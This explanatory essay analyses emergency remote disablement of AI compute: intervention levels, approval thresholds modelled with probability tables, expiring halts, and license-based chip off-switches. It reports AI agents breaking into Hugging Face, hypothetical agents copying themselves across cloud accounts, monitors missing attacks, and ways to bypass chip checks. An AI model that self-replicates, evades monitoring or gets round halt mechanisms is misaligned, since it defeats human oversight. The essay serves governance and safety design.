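# Speed and Checks in the Emergency Remote Disablement of AI Compute

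## What remote disablement is and why speed conflicts with checks

Modern AI models run on specialized chips, often thousands at once, in data centers that use large amounts of electricity. This computing power, known in the field as "compute", interests regulators because it is the most physical part of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and send anywhere, whereas chips have to be made, shipped, housed and plugged in, and a small number of companies dominate the key steps of making them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through compute on these properties.

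Remote disablement means stopping or slowing AI computation by an order or signal from elsewhere. Two kinds of emergency could call for it. In a loss of control, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, which might be breaking into other machines or copying itself onto them. In a case of misuse, the system does what its user asks, but the user is causing harm, for example by attacking a hospital network. Either could unfold in minutes. But the same mechanism could also disable a rival company's systems or a whole country's, so many proposals require several independent parties to approve its use first, which may take too long in an emergency.

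### Where a halt can act

In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. AI has many partial switches, controlled by different parties, and no single switch that shuts off everything.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort these partial switches into "intervention levels", running from the hardware up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts online. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", meaning whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order. The owner may well be neither the developer of the AI nor the owner of the technology. And each level offers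 narrow actions as well as broad ones. On the network, for instance, an operator can block a single internet address for a while or cut the connections among many. Six levels matter most for remote disablement:

| Level | Who usually holds the switch | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data center operator, or whoever issues the chip's permissions | Disconnect or slow one chip | Stop every chip of one type |
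| Cloud account | The cloud company that rents out the computers | Suspend one account | Suspend every account of a large customer |
| Model service | The AI company | Block one user | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Network | Internet providers, data center operator | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site |
| Facility | Data center operator | Shut down one rack of servers | Shut down the building |
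| Power supply | Electric utility; the site itself for its backup power | Cut the feed to one building | Cut the feed to a district |

How well these work depends mostly on whether anyone knows where the dangerous system is running. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind any off switch: that people identify the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard.

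Cutting the power supply is probably the least dependable method, even though it looks like the ultimate backstop. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system. They also point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Disablement at the chip level is the most precise in principle but the least developed. It relies on the chip license, a signed, time-limited permission without which a suitably designed chip stops or slows.

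A graduated response is a set of measures of increasing severity, from throttling one account to shutting down a whole facility, that lets the responder start with the least disruptive measure likely to work. Some emergencies call for a more severe first measure than others. Feldgoise and colleagues compare a malicious customer of a commercial model, whom the AI company can block by address or account, with an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Stopping the escaped agent may require using several broad switches at once, and more coordination among their owners. So the emergency that leaves the least time is also likely to involve the most people, even before any law requires approvals.

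### The four parts of response time

The time from the start of dangerous activity to an effective halt is a sum:

time to halt = detection + decision + authorization + execution

Detection lasts until a person or monitoring program notices that something is wrong. During the decision stage, responders work out what is happening and which measure fits. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions to answer: where the incident originates, what the least disruptive effective measure is, who owns the switch for it and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Authorization lasts until whoever has the right to order the halt consents. Execution includes carrying out the order and checking that the computation has stopped.

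Extra approvals lengthen authorization. They also lengthen the decision, because signers need evidence before they consent, and someone has to assemble it in a form they can see. Sastry and colleagues raised this problem for votes on large computing jobs, where the relevant details may be personal or commercially sensitive. Approvals don't slow detection, and they add little to execution time if operators prepare while the signers deliberate.

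OpenAI's internal procedure shows how the parts trade off. The company overhauled its response system after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a monitoring model now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. The responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This removes the wait for authorization, since the people on duty already have the power to pause, and the activity still stops if they can't decide. Earlier detection saves even more time. If approvals took an hour, streamlining them could have saved at most that hour, while OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

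Monitoring still misses many attacks, though. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reported that the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If no monitor catches an attack, the detection term has no upper limit.

OpenAI also had the easier task of halting its own agents on its own authority. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign group's argument for emergency powers, describes a harder situation, in which a developer spots a serious problem in another company's system and might need hours or days to reach and persuade the right people. That delay comes from having no rule, rather than from a rule requiring several approvals, so a formal approval threshold with named signers on call could be faster.

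*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) provides some evidence on which part fails most often. It used two language models to code about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of those. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, informational and economic harms such as deepfakes and fraud mostly involved situations where somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. For physical harms and autonomous systems, the technical capacity was mostly what was missing. Few of these incidents resemble a runaway system in a data center, so the percentages do not transfer to that case. Still, the pattern suggests that for the most worrying autonomous systems, quicker authorization will help only where someone has already built a working switch.

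### Late halts and wrongful halts

A late halt means stopping a dangerous system too slowly or not at all. A wrongful halt means stopping compute that should have kept running, through mistake or abuse.

Perez shows both with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without asking. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The halt came late even though the authorization time was zero. Open access also lets people press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure riders.

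A runaway AI agent might rent cloud accounts under false names and copy itself into each one. Halting it in the first ten minutes might mean reaching two accounts at one company, but by the next morning there could be hundreds of accounts in several countries. The delay would add to the damage and make the agent harder to stop. In another case, a criminal group might use a commercial model to find security holes in a water utility's software. The AI company could block the group's account in seconds, but if it must first convene a panel, the attackers may find the holes they need before it acts.

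An official who holds the switch could wrongfully halt a rival's data center by citing a secret report of a rogue system inside. The rival might be a foreign state or a company that funded the official's opponents. From outside, this looks the same as a real emergency with classified evidence, and the victims cannot easily prove otherwise in the first few hours. A wrongful halt can also happen without an official's involvement. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

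A government halt has already led to a dispute over which error was at issue. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It arrived at 5:21 p.m., and press coverage cited by Perez put the time to comply at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company objected that the government had shown it only a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

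Nobody outside the government can say with confidence whether the order was a justified precaution. One signature was enough to issue it quickly, and the halt was broad because the government lacked a narrower tool. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has blunt instruments and no proportionate remedies. Even a well-founded order wrongfully halts users it had no reason to reach.

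### Approval thresholds and three ways to ease them

The usual protection against wrongful halts is an approval threshold. Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs approval from at least k of n named signers, which can be people or organizations. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, any three of the five signers can approve an action, often with cryptographic signatures. This prevents a corrupt or mistaken signer from acting alone. Raising k makes abuse harder, but it also makes a needed halt more likely to be delayed because a signer is asleep. The size of each effect depends on how quickly signers respond and how independently they judge.

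Three devices could keep much of the protection while giving back some of the time.

Delegated emergency authority is power that a larger group gives in advance to one person or a small group, who may then act without the usual approvals. The larger group debates who should hold the power before an emergency, so only the delegate has to act during one. OpenAI's responders work this way within a single company. Because the delegate can be wrong or bribed, the grant normally limits what the delegate may stop and for how long.

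Automatic expiry sets those time limits. An order or a power ends at a fixed moment unless someone renews it, so a halt that nobody can justify ends without anyone having to challenge it. This limits the damage from a wrongful halt, but if renewal fails for a bad reason, such as a deadlock among the signers, a dangerous system comes back on.

In after-the-fact review, a court, legislature or wider group examines an emergency order once it has taken effect. This does not delay the emergency response. The review can lift a bad order, compensate the victims and punish abuse, and the prospect of punishment may deter an official who cares about the consequences. But it cannot restore the time lost before the ruling, and it depends on the record the responders kept. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments and asked for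 a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The idea of dividing control over AI chips among several parties is borrowed from nuclear weapons. In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues described a speculative measure for extreme cases, in which several parties would share the "start switch" for large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Chips would begin a job only after all the parties, who might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body, had signed it cryptographically. As a precedent, they cite permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon locked until several authorized people act together. The military's two-person rule is based on the same reasoning. Nobody handles a weapon or performs a critical launch step alone, because one person's error, breakdown or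 treachery should never be enough to set off a weapon.

That reasoning fits the start of a training run fairly well but fits an emergency halt badly. If a signer fails to answer a request to launch a missile or start a training run, nothing changes, but if a signer fails to answer a request for a halt, the dangerous system keeps running. The nuclear multi-approval rule protects against action, and in a loss of control the greater danger may be inaction. A designer can instead ask the signers to approve continued operation at intervals, as chip licenses do, but then any absent signer could cause a wrongful halt.

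The other difference is reversibility. Nobody can recall a launched missile. A halt usually can be undone, since the chips are still there, the operator can restore power, and the model's files survive on disk. Fable 5 was dark for 18 days, by Rasser's count, and then the public had it back. So the cost of a wrongful halt behaves roughly like

cost = restart cost + (cost per hour × hours halted)

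and the hourly cost itself tends to climb, as backups run out, deadlines pass and customers move elsewhere. An hour's mistaken stop may amount to a nuisance, while a month could ruin a company. A nuclear launch has no such curve, because the full loss comes at once. This gives a reason to ask for few approvals to begin a halt and more to prolong it, which nuclear practice has no use for.

The argument has limits, because some short halts do permanent harm, for example when the compute supports a surgical system, or when a hostile government switches off its opponent's data centers in the first hour of a military crisis. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, which operators have to shut down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Whoever holds the switch could also harass a target with a series of short halts, each of which does little harm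 by itself. A rule that makes the first halt easy therefore needs to limit repetition and list the facilities that require more care to stop.

Sastry and colleagues also saw a problem with their own proposal. Sharing control spreads power because no party can act alone, but requiring unanimity gives every party a veto. One signer could use its veto to block the halt of a dangerous system, perhaps its own. This is one reason to set k below n, so that a halt doesn't need every signature.

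### Nvidia's objection to any kill switch

All of this assumes that the switch should exist, but Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes building one into chips. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, while legislators in Washington were promoting a Chip Security Act. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* discusses the company's reply, published in English and Chinese, in the context of both events. In that reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote for the company that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

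The core argument is that a built-in means of disabling chips is a security risk because it creates a single point of failure. Anyone who steals or breaks it could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and everything else that runs on the same hardware. Reber cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, in which researchers soon found basic flaws. The post also compares a chip kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, had already raised a commercial concern, warning that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral American shutdown of their computers.

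Defenders of chip controls answer in two different ways. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that Nvidia is attacking something the bill does not contain. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill is about verifying where chips are, and that its text rules out kill switches. Nvidia may privately agree that location tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that company staff told him they could implement it. But tracking a chip is different from disabling it remotely, so this answer does not address the objection to remote disablement.

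People who want chips that enforce limits have to answer this objection directly. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes mechanisms on AI chips that would be fully open source, open to audit, resistant to tampering even by states, and controlled by several countries. Openness is a fair reply to the charge of a secret backdoor, and multiparty control addresses Castro's fear of one government acting alone. Multiparty control also means that a thief who steals one signer's key cannot stop anything. The Clipper precedent still applies, however, because a flaw in the mechanism itself would let an attacker bypass all the signers at once. Sastry and colleagues concede that criminals or a misaligned AI system might turn remote enforcement against the computing infrastructure, and they think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

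Nvidia's case is therefore strongest against a hurried or secret mechanism in every chip. It is much weaker against switches at the other levels, which already exist because cloud companies and AI developers need them to run their businesses. The June 2026 order took two models offline worldwide without any special feature in the chips.

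## What each extra approval costs in time and buys in safety

A small model can roughly estimate the trade-off between late and wrongful halts. Suppose seven signers can approve a halt, and an alert reaches all of them at once. They respond independently, after 30 minutes on average. If the emergency is real, everyone who responds approves. If the request is wrongful, each signer has a 2 percent chance of approving it through error, bribery or pressure. These inputs are illustrative, since shared approval for AI chips is still mostly an idea. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that need a license to run, leaves approval by several independent parties to future work.

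### The wait for each approval

The model uses exponential waiting times. This means that a signer who has been silent for 20 minutes is exactly as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has just received the alert. With seven people still to answer, the first approval takes 30/7 minutes on average. Six remain, so the second takes another 30/6 minutes, the third another 30/5, and so on:

expected wait for the k-th approval = 30 × (1/7 + 1/6 + … + 1/(7 − k + 1)) minutes

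Three approvals therefore take 4.3 + 5 + 6, or about 15 minutes. Each wait is longer than the last because fewer people are left who could give the next approval. The formula is standard in computer engineering. *On the Delay-Storage Trade-off in Content Download from Coded Distributed Storage Systems* (2013) uses it to calculate the time to fetch any k of n blocks of data, and *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018) applies it to calculations split among many machines.

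Averages hide the bad days, so it also helps to ask how often the approvals arrive before a deadline. A signer answers within an hour with probability 1 − e^(−60/30), which is 86.5 percent. The chance that at least k of n signers do something, when each does it independently with probability p, is given by the binomial formula:

P(at least k of n) = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

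Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j signers out of n. Setting p to 0.865 gives the chance of approving a real emergency within the hour, and setting it to 0.02 gives the chance that a wrongful request succeeds.

| Approvals needed (of 7) | Average wait | Real halt approved within an hour | Wrongful halt passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 2 | 9 min | over 99.9% | 1 in 127 |
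| 3 | 15 min | 99.9% | 1 in 3,800 |
| 4 | 23 min | 99.2% | 1 in 187,000 |
| 5 | 33 min | 94.3% | 1 in 15 million |
| 6 | 48 min | 75.7% | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| 7 | 78 min | 36.1% | 1 in 780 billion |

The second and third approvals seem worth the delay, because together they add 11 minutes and remove nearly all of the 13 percent risk. The sixth and seventh add another 45 minutes to reduce a risk that was already negligible.

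Asking everyone at once saves a lot of time. If the request went from one signer to the next, three approvals would take 90 minutes and five would take two and a half hours. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compared organizations that evaluate projects together with ones that pass them up a chain, and also found that the committee loses the least time and the chain the most. The committee requires more labor, though, because all seven people drop what they are doing for every alert.

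High thresholds are also more sensitive to signers who are unavailable or refuse. If two of the seven signers are asleep, the average time to get three approvals rises from 15 minutes to 24, while the average time to get five rises from 33 minutes to 69, because everyone who is awake has to approve. If each signer instead has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the chance of getting three approvals within an hour stays almost the same, at 99.2 percent, but the chance of getting five drops to 81 percent.

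### Choosing the threshold

Sah and Stiglitz used the same binomial formula to study a committee's two errors, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. They showed that the best number of required approvals rises as the share of bad projects grows, or as the loss from a bad project grows relative to the gain from a good one. *Are qualified majority rules special?* reaches a related result, in which the best majority depends on the prior bias toward the status quo, the members' ability and the group's size.

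Suppose that a halt requested from the seven signers counts as late if it lacks approval after an hour, and that real emergencies and wrongful requests are equally common. If a late halt and a wrongful one are equally bad, requiring three approvals gives the smallest expected loss. The best number falls to two if a late halt is a hundred times worse, and rises to four if a wrongful halt is a hundred times worse. It also rises to four if the monitoring system raises a hundred false alarms for every real one. So people who strongly disagree about the stakes might still choose nearly the same threshold, at least while the signers are independent.

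A larger pool of signers can improve speed and safety together. With 15 signers and a threshold of five, the average wait is about 12 minutes and one in 123,000 wrongful requests passes. This is both faster and safer than requiring three approvals from seven signers. Sah and Stiglitz found that, in general, a larger committee should require more approvals, but the number required should grow by less than the committee does.

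*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) also treats the threshold on a digital wallet as a choice that minimizes expected loss. A high threshold keeps thieves out but may lock out an owner who has lost some keys. Counterintuitively, an owner who puts the keys in a safe should raise the threshold. The safe makes it even harder for a thief to collect many keys, so a high threshold prevents more theft for the same risk of lockout. By the same logic, making signers easier to reach in an emergency is a reason to require more of them.

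A plain k-of-n rule ignores refusals. A threshold of three, for example, treats three approvals with four signers yet to answer the same as three approvals and four refusals. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, derive a better rule for votes that arrive over time before a deadline. It stops the vote once one side's lead is large enough, given how many people have voted and how much time is left, and the required lead falls to zero at the deadline. They replayed past referendums on Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote on proposals. With a 2 percent error tolerance, the rule would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28, about 15 days sooner than the existing mechanism, and would have changed the outcome in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Removing the last percentage point of error would have used up all the time saved. An emergency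 panel works in minutes rather than weeks, but it too could treat early refusals as a warning.

### When signers fail together

The tiny probabilities in the table assume independence, as does the classic argument for trusting groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces that argument to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes almost certainly right as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* also notes that people who do not influence one another may still err together because they share evidence or habits of thought. For example, seven signers in seven countries who have never spoken could all rely on the same forged log.

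We now add two shared failures, each with a 5 percent probability. In a real emergency, an outage may cut off all the signers for the first four hours. When a request is wrongful, false evidence or political pressure may persuade every signer to approve it. Each result is then a weighted average of the independent case (95 percent) and the shared failure (5 percent).

| Approvals needed | Average wait | Real halt approved within an hour | Wrongful halt passes |
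|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min, now 16 | over 99.9%, now 95.0% | 13%, now 17.5% |
| 3 | 15 min, now 27 | 99.9%, now 94.9% | 1 in 3,800, now 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 33 min, now 45 | 94.3%, now 89.6% | 1 in 15 million, now 1 in 20 |

Going from three approvals to five used to divide the risk of a wrongful halt by about 4,000. Now it reduces the risk from 5.03 percent to 5.00 percent and adds the same wait as before.

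Dietrich and List (2002) proved the general version in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. As a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot take it any higher. Their formula is a weighted average of the same kind, but it allows some jurors to recognize misleading evidence. Extra signers therefore still help if they are skeptical in different ways. If the forgery fools each signer only half the time, a wrongful halt passes with a probability of 3.9 percent at three approvals and 1.1 percent at five.

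The correlation between signers' errors does not by itself determine the risk. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) takes a model in which an outside opinion leader sways the voters and restates it in standard measures of correlation. The forgery that fools everyone acts much like that leader, and gives any two signers' errors a correlation of about 0.7. But *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) discusses work by Kaniovski showing that groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. A designer therefore needs to know what the signers share, such as a phone network, an employer or a single source of evidence.

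Failures that affect all approvers at once do not change which threshold is best, because they add the same loss at every threshold, but they make the choice matter much less. In the example where both errors are equally harmful, choosing three approvals over two or four reduces the expected loss by a factor of about eight without shared failures, but by only about 6 percent with them. Adding a second communication channel and a second source of evidence would probably do more good than arguing over the threshold.

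### Letting one signer halt for a few hours

Another way to get a fast halt is to let any one signer halt a target for T hours, after which the halt expires automatically. If each hour causes a loss of c, one wrongful use causes a loss of at most cT, plus any loss from restarting. The hourly loss has to include harm to bystanders. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that switching off a whole chip also stops other work on the same system. Slowing the chip instead would lower c.

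The limit has no effect if the signer can reissue the order. If T is four hours, 108 consecutive orders would keep a system off for 18 days, the same length of time that Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026. Allowing each signer only one order is not enough, because seven signers taking turns could still keep the system off for 28 hours. The rule has to apply to the target, requiring more signers to renew a halt or to start a new one on the same system within a set period.

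A two-stage rule does this, and some blockchain committees already use one. Here is how it would work with the seven signers:

1. The alert goes to all seven, and the first approval halts the target for four hours. This takes about 4 minutes on average.
2. The other signers continue to examine the evidence. If five of the seven have approved by the end of the four hours, the halt continues for a longer fixed term.
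3. Otherwise the target restarts, and no single signer may stop it again for the same reason.

In a real emergency, the chance that fewer than four of the other six signers answer within those four hours is about 1 in 1.3 billion. The figure is this low mostly because it assumes that the signers respond independently. If an outage begins just after the first approval and lasts four hours, the halt expires before anyone can extend it, and the dangerous system comes back on. A first stage of six hours would leave two hours after the outage, which is enough to collect the four missing approvals in all but about 1 in 8,500 cases. It would also add two hours of costs whenever the halt is wrongful.

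The rule trades some protection against wrongful requests for speed. About 13 percent of wrongful requests lead to a four-hour halt, so the average loss is roughly half an hour of halted compute per request. Under a rule that needs three approvals but has no expiry, a wrongful halt lasts 30 days, until a court lifts it. If the signers are independent, the average loss under that rule is only 0.2 hours per wrongful request. It looks better on this measure, but it takes 11 minutes longer to stop a real emergency.

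The 5 percent chance of a deception that fools everyone reverses the ranking if the deception is exposed within four hours. The three-approval rule then loses an average of 36 hours per request, and the two-stage rule loses 0.7. If the deception isn't exposed in that time, all the signers vote to extend the halt, and the two rules do about equally badly. The expiry therefore helps most when somebody uses the first few hours to check the evidence. The comparison assumes that exposing the deception doesn't automatically end the 30-day halt, so letting signers cancel a halt quickly would narrow the gap.

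The 2 percent figure may understate the risk of the fast first stage. Dandach, Carli and Bullo (2010), in *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation*, studied groups that act as soon as a set number of members agree. When one member is enough, a large group decides at the earliest moment anyone could, and its accuracy is only that of an individual at that moment, which may be very poor. The first signer to approve might not have read the evidence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), many states would reject remote disablement because concentrated authority over it gives geopolitical leverage. The two-stage rule gives any one signer that leverage for four hours.

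After-the-fact review could make each signer more careful. If fear of punishment halved each signer's error rate to 1 percent, the chance of a wrongful first-stage halt would drop from 13 to 7 percent. Under a three-approval rule, the same improvement would reduce the risk nearly eightfold, to 1 in 29,000. Review therefore reduces the risk by a larger factor when several approvals are required, but it does little about signers who are honestly deceived.

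Ray and Saraswathi also studied thresholds that change over time. In most of their cases the threshold should fall, because owners gradually lose their keys. It should rise only if thieves gain access faster than owners lose it. The two-stage rule instead raises the threshold because a long halt costs more and leaves time to reach more signers.

### When a few minutes matter

Whether 11 minutes are worth a higher risk of abuse depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose it doubles every 10 minutes, as it might while an AI agent copies itself from machine to machine. After the average wait for five approvals, 33 minutes, the harm would be about 10 times its starting level. But the average harm is worse than the harm after an average wait, since a long delay adds far more than a short one saves. With exponential waiting times, the average works out as a product with one factor for each approval:

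average growth in harm = 7/(7 − g) × 6/(6 − g) × … × (7 − k + 1)/(7 − k + 1 − g)

Here g is the growth of the harm over one signer's average response time, 30 × ln 2 / 10, or about 2.08. The average harm grows by a factor of 1.4 while waiting for one approval, 3.7 for three and 25 for five. For six or seven approvals the average is infinite, because the harm grows faster than the last few signers answer. In practice the number of machines that can be infected limits the harm, so an infinite average means that rare, very long waits account for most of the total.

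If the harm doubles once a day instead, waiting for five approvals adds 1.6 percent to it, so there is little reason to accept a lower threshold. The first stage of the two-stage rule is valuable mainly in fast emergencies. Even then it fails in a shared outage, because a rule that needs one approval works no better than one that needs five when nobody can reach a signer. In four hours of such an emergency, the harm would double 24 times, multiplying it almost 17 million times if nothing else limits it. Only giving someone on site the authority to act, and a switch that works without the network, would cover a shared outage.

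When detection is slow, the number of approvals may matter little. If a dangerous system runs unnoticed for a day, requiring five approvals instead of one adds 28 minutes, or about 2 percent of the total delay. If the system has already sent stolen data elsewhere, halting it will not bring the data back. But if the harm is still doubling every 10 minutes when someone notices it, approval time matters however late the discovery. Another 10 minutes of deliberation doubles the harm again, and the later the discovery, the more harm each doubling adds.

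## AI chips that stop unless their license is renewed

A licensed chip stops by itself when an authority stops renewing its permission, so nobody has to act to halt it. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the main reason for this design is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection.

### How an embedded off-switch works

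The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, all over an AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. The licensing cycle runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operations it controls are off.
2. Each block generates a fresh 128-bit random number, known as a nonce. The chip collects the nonces, about 10 kilobytes in all, and the owner passes them to the authority.
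3. If the authority approves, it signs a license over each nonce with its private key, a secret number that nobody else holds.
4. Each block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the operation stops until a new license arrives.

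The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a license. Each license is valid only for the nonce its signature covers, and a 128-bit random nonce practically never repeats. The chip stores only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart won't find a secret they could use to forge licenses.

The large number of blocks protects against physical tampering because an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, whereas attackers in computer security normally have to succeed only once. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5 percent to the transistor count of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

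The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a dangerous system could delay a halt by working slowly. A license sized for one day at full speed lasts two days at half speed. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so anyone who can briefly interrupt the power can stop the chip until the authority renews its license. An ordinary blackout also stops every chip in the building until its license is renewed.

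### Firmware licenses and sealed enclosures

James Petrie, who designed the embedded version, had earlier proposed one that would be quicker to introduce and need no new hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), he estimated that a change to the firmware, the low-level software built into a device, could bring licensing to existing chips within a year. Each license is a small file containing a license number, the identity of one chip and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, enough for about eight days on an Nvidia A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles a second. To prevent reuse, the chip records the last license's number and accepts only higher numbers.

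That record needs memory that the owner can't rewrite, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of such bits to spare. If each license uses up one bit, 100 bits over five years allow one license every 18 days, which is far too slow for an emergency. As an alternative, Petrie proposed that the chip include random data in each request, as the embedded version now does.

Owners could also stockpile firmware licenses. An owner with ten unused eight-day licenses could keep a chip running for 80 days after the authority stopped signing. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof from the chip that it has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. The embedded version doesn't entirely remove this problem, because allowances add up, so the authority still has to limit how often it signs.

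The firmware version is more vulnerable to physical attack because the crucial check happens in one place. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe how an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that altered firmware passes.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a third approach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can block it. The processor can therefore do more than switch the chip on or off. For example, it can limit the size of a training run.

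A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough for checking how the owner used the chip in the past. To enforce a future halt, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that also permanently disables the chip if somebody tampers with it. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A remote halt would leave the chip intact and ready for a new license.

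A chip need not stop completely when its license expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that always permits some computing, such as work on small clusters of chips or the use of models that authorities have approved as safe. A wrongful halt then does less harm. But a dangerous system that fits within the baseline keeps running, and the authority can't force owners to install a fix if the baseline has a loophole.

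*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the two hardware designs. Thousands of blocks provide redundancy, but they are exposed across the chip, and 40,000 transistors per block seems barely enough once engineers add defenses against voltage attacks and eavesdropping on power use. A single enclosed processor is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through it would slow the chip.

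### What exists in 2026

The same survey rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware in April 2026. It classed off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes, and control by several signers one step lower, as "speculative". Some components are already on sale, though. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, a commercial system in which customers buy licenses to unlock processor functions.

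| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware that blocks older versions | On sale, for example in Nvidia's H100 |
| Paid licenses that unlock chip functions | On sale as Intel On Demand |
| Firmware licenses for AI chips | Design published in 2024 |
| Security blocks spread through a chip | Design published in 2025 |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Design, with a prototype that measures power use |
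| Hardware throttling of AI work | Tested in simulation in 2026 |
| Licenses that need several signers | Concept, no prototype |

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described work on a FlexHEG proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

New hardware also takes years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated FlexHEG hardware would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on it. If work started at the end of 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Until then, a dangerous system could run on older chips that need no license.

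### Refusals instead of approvals

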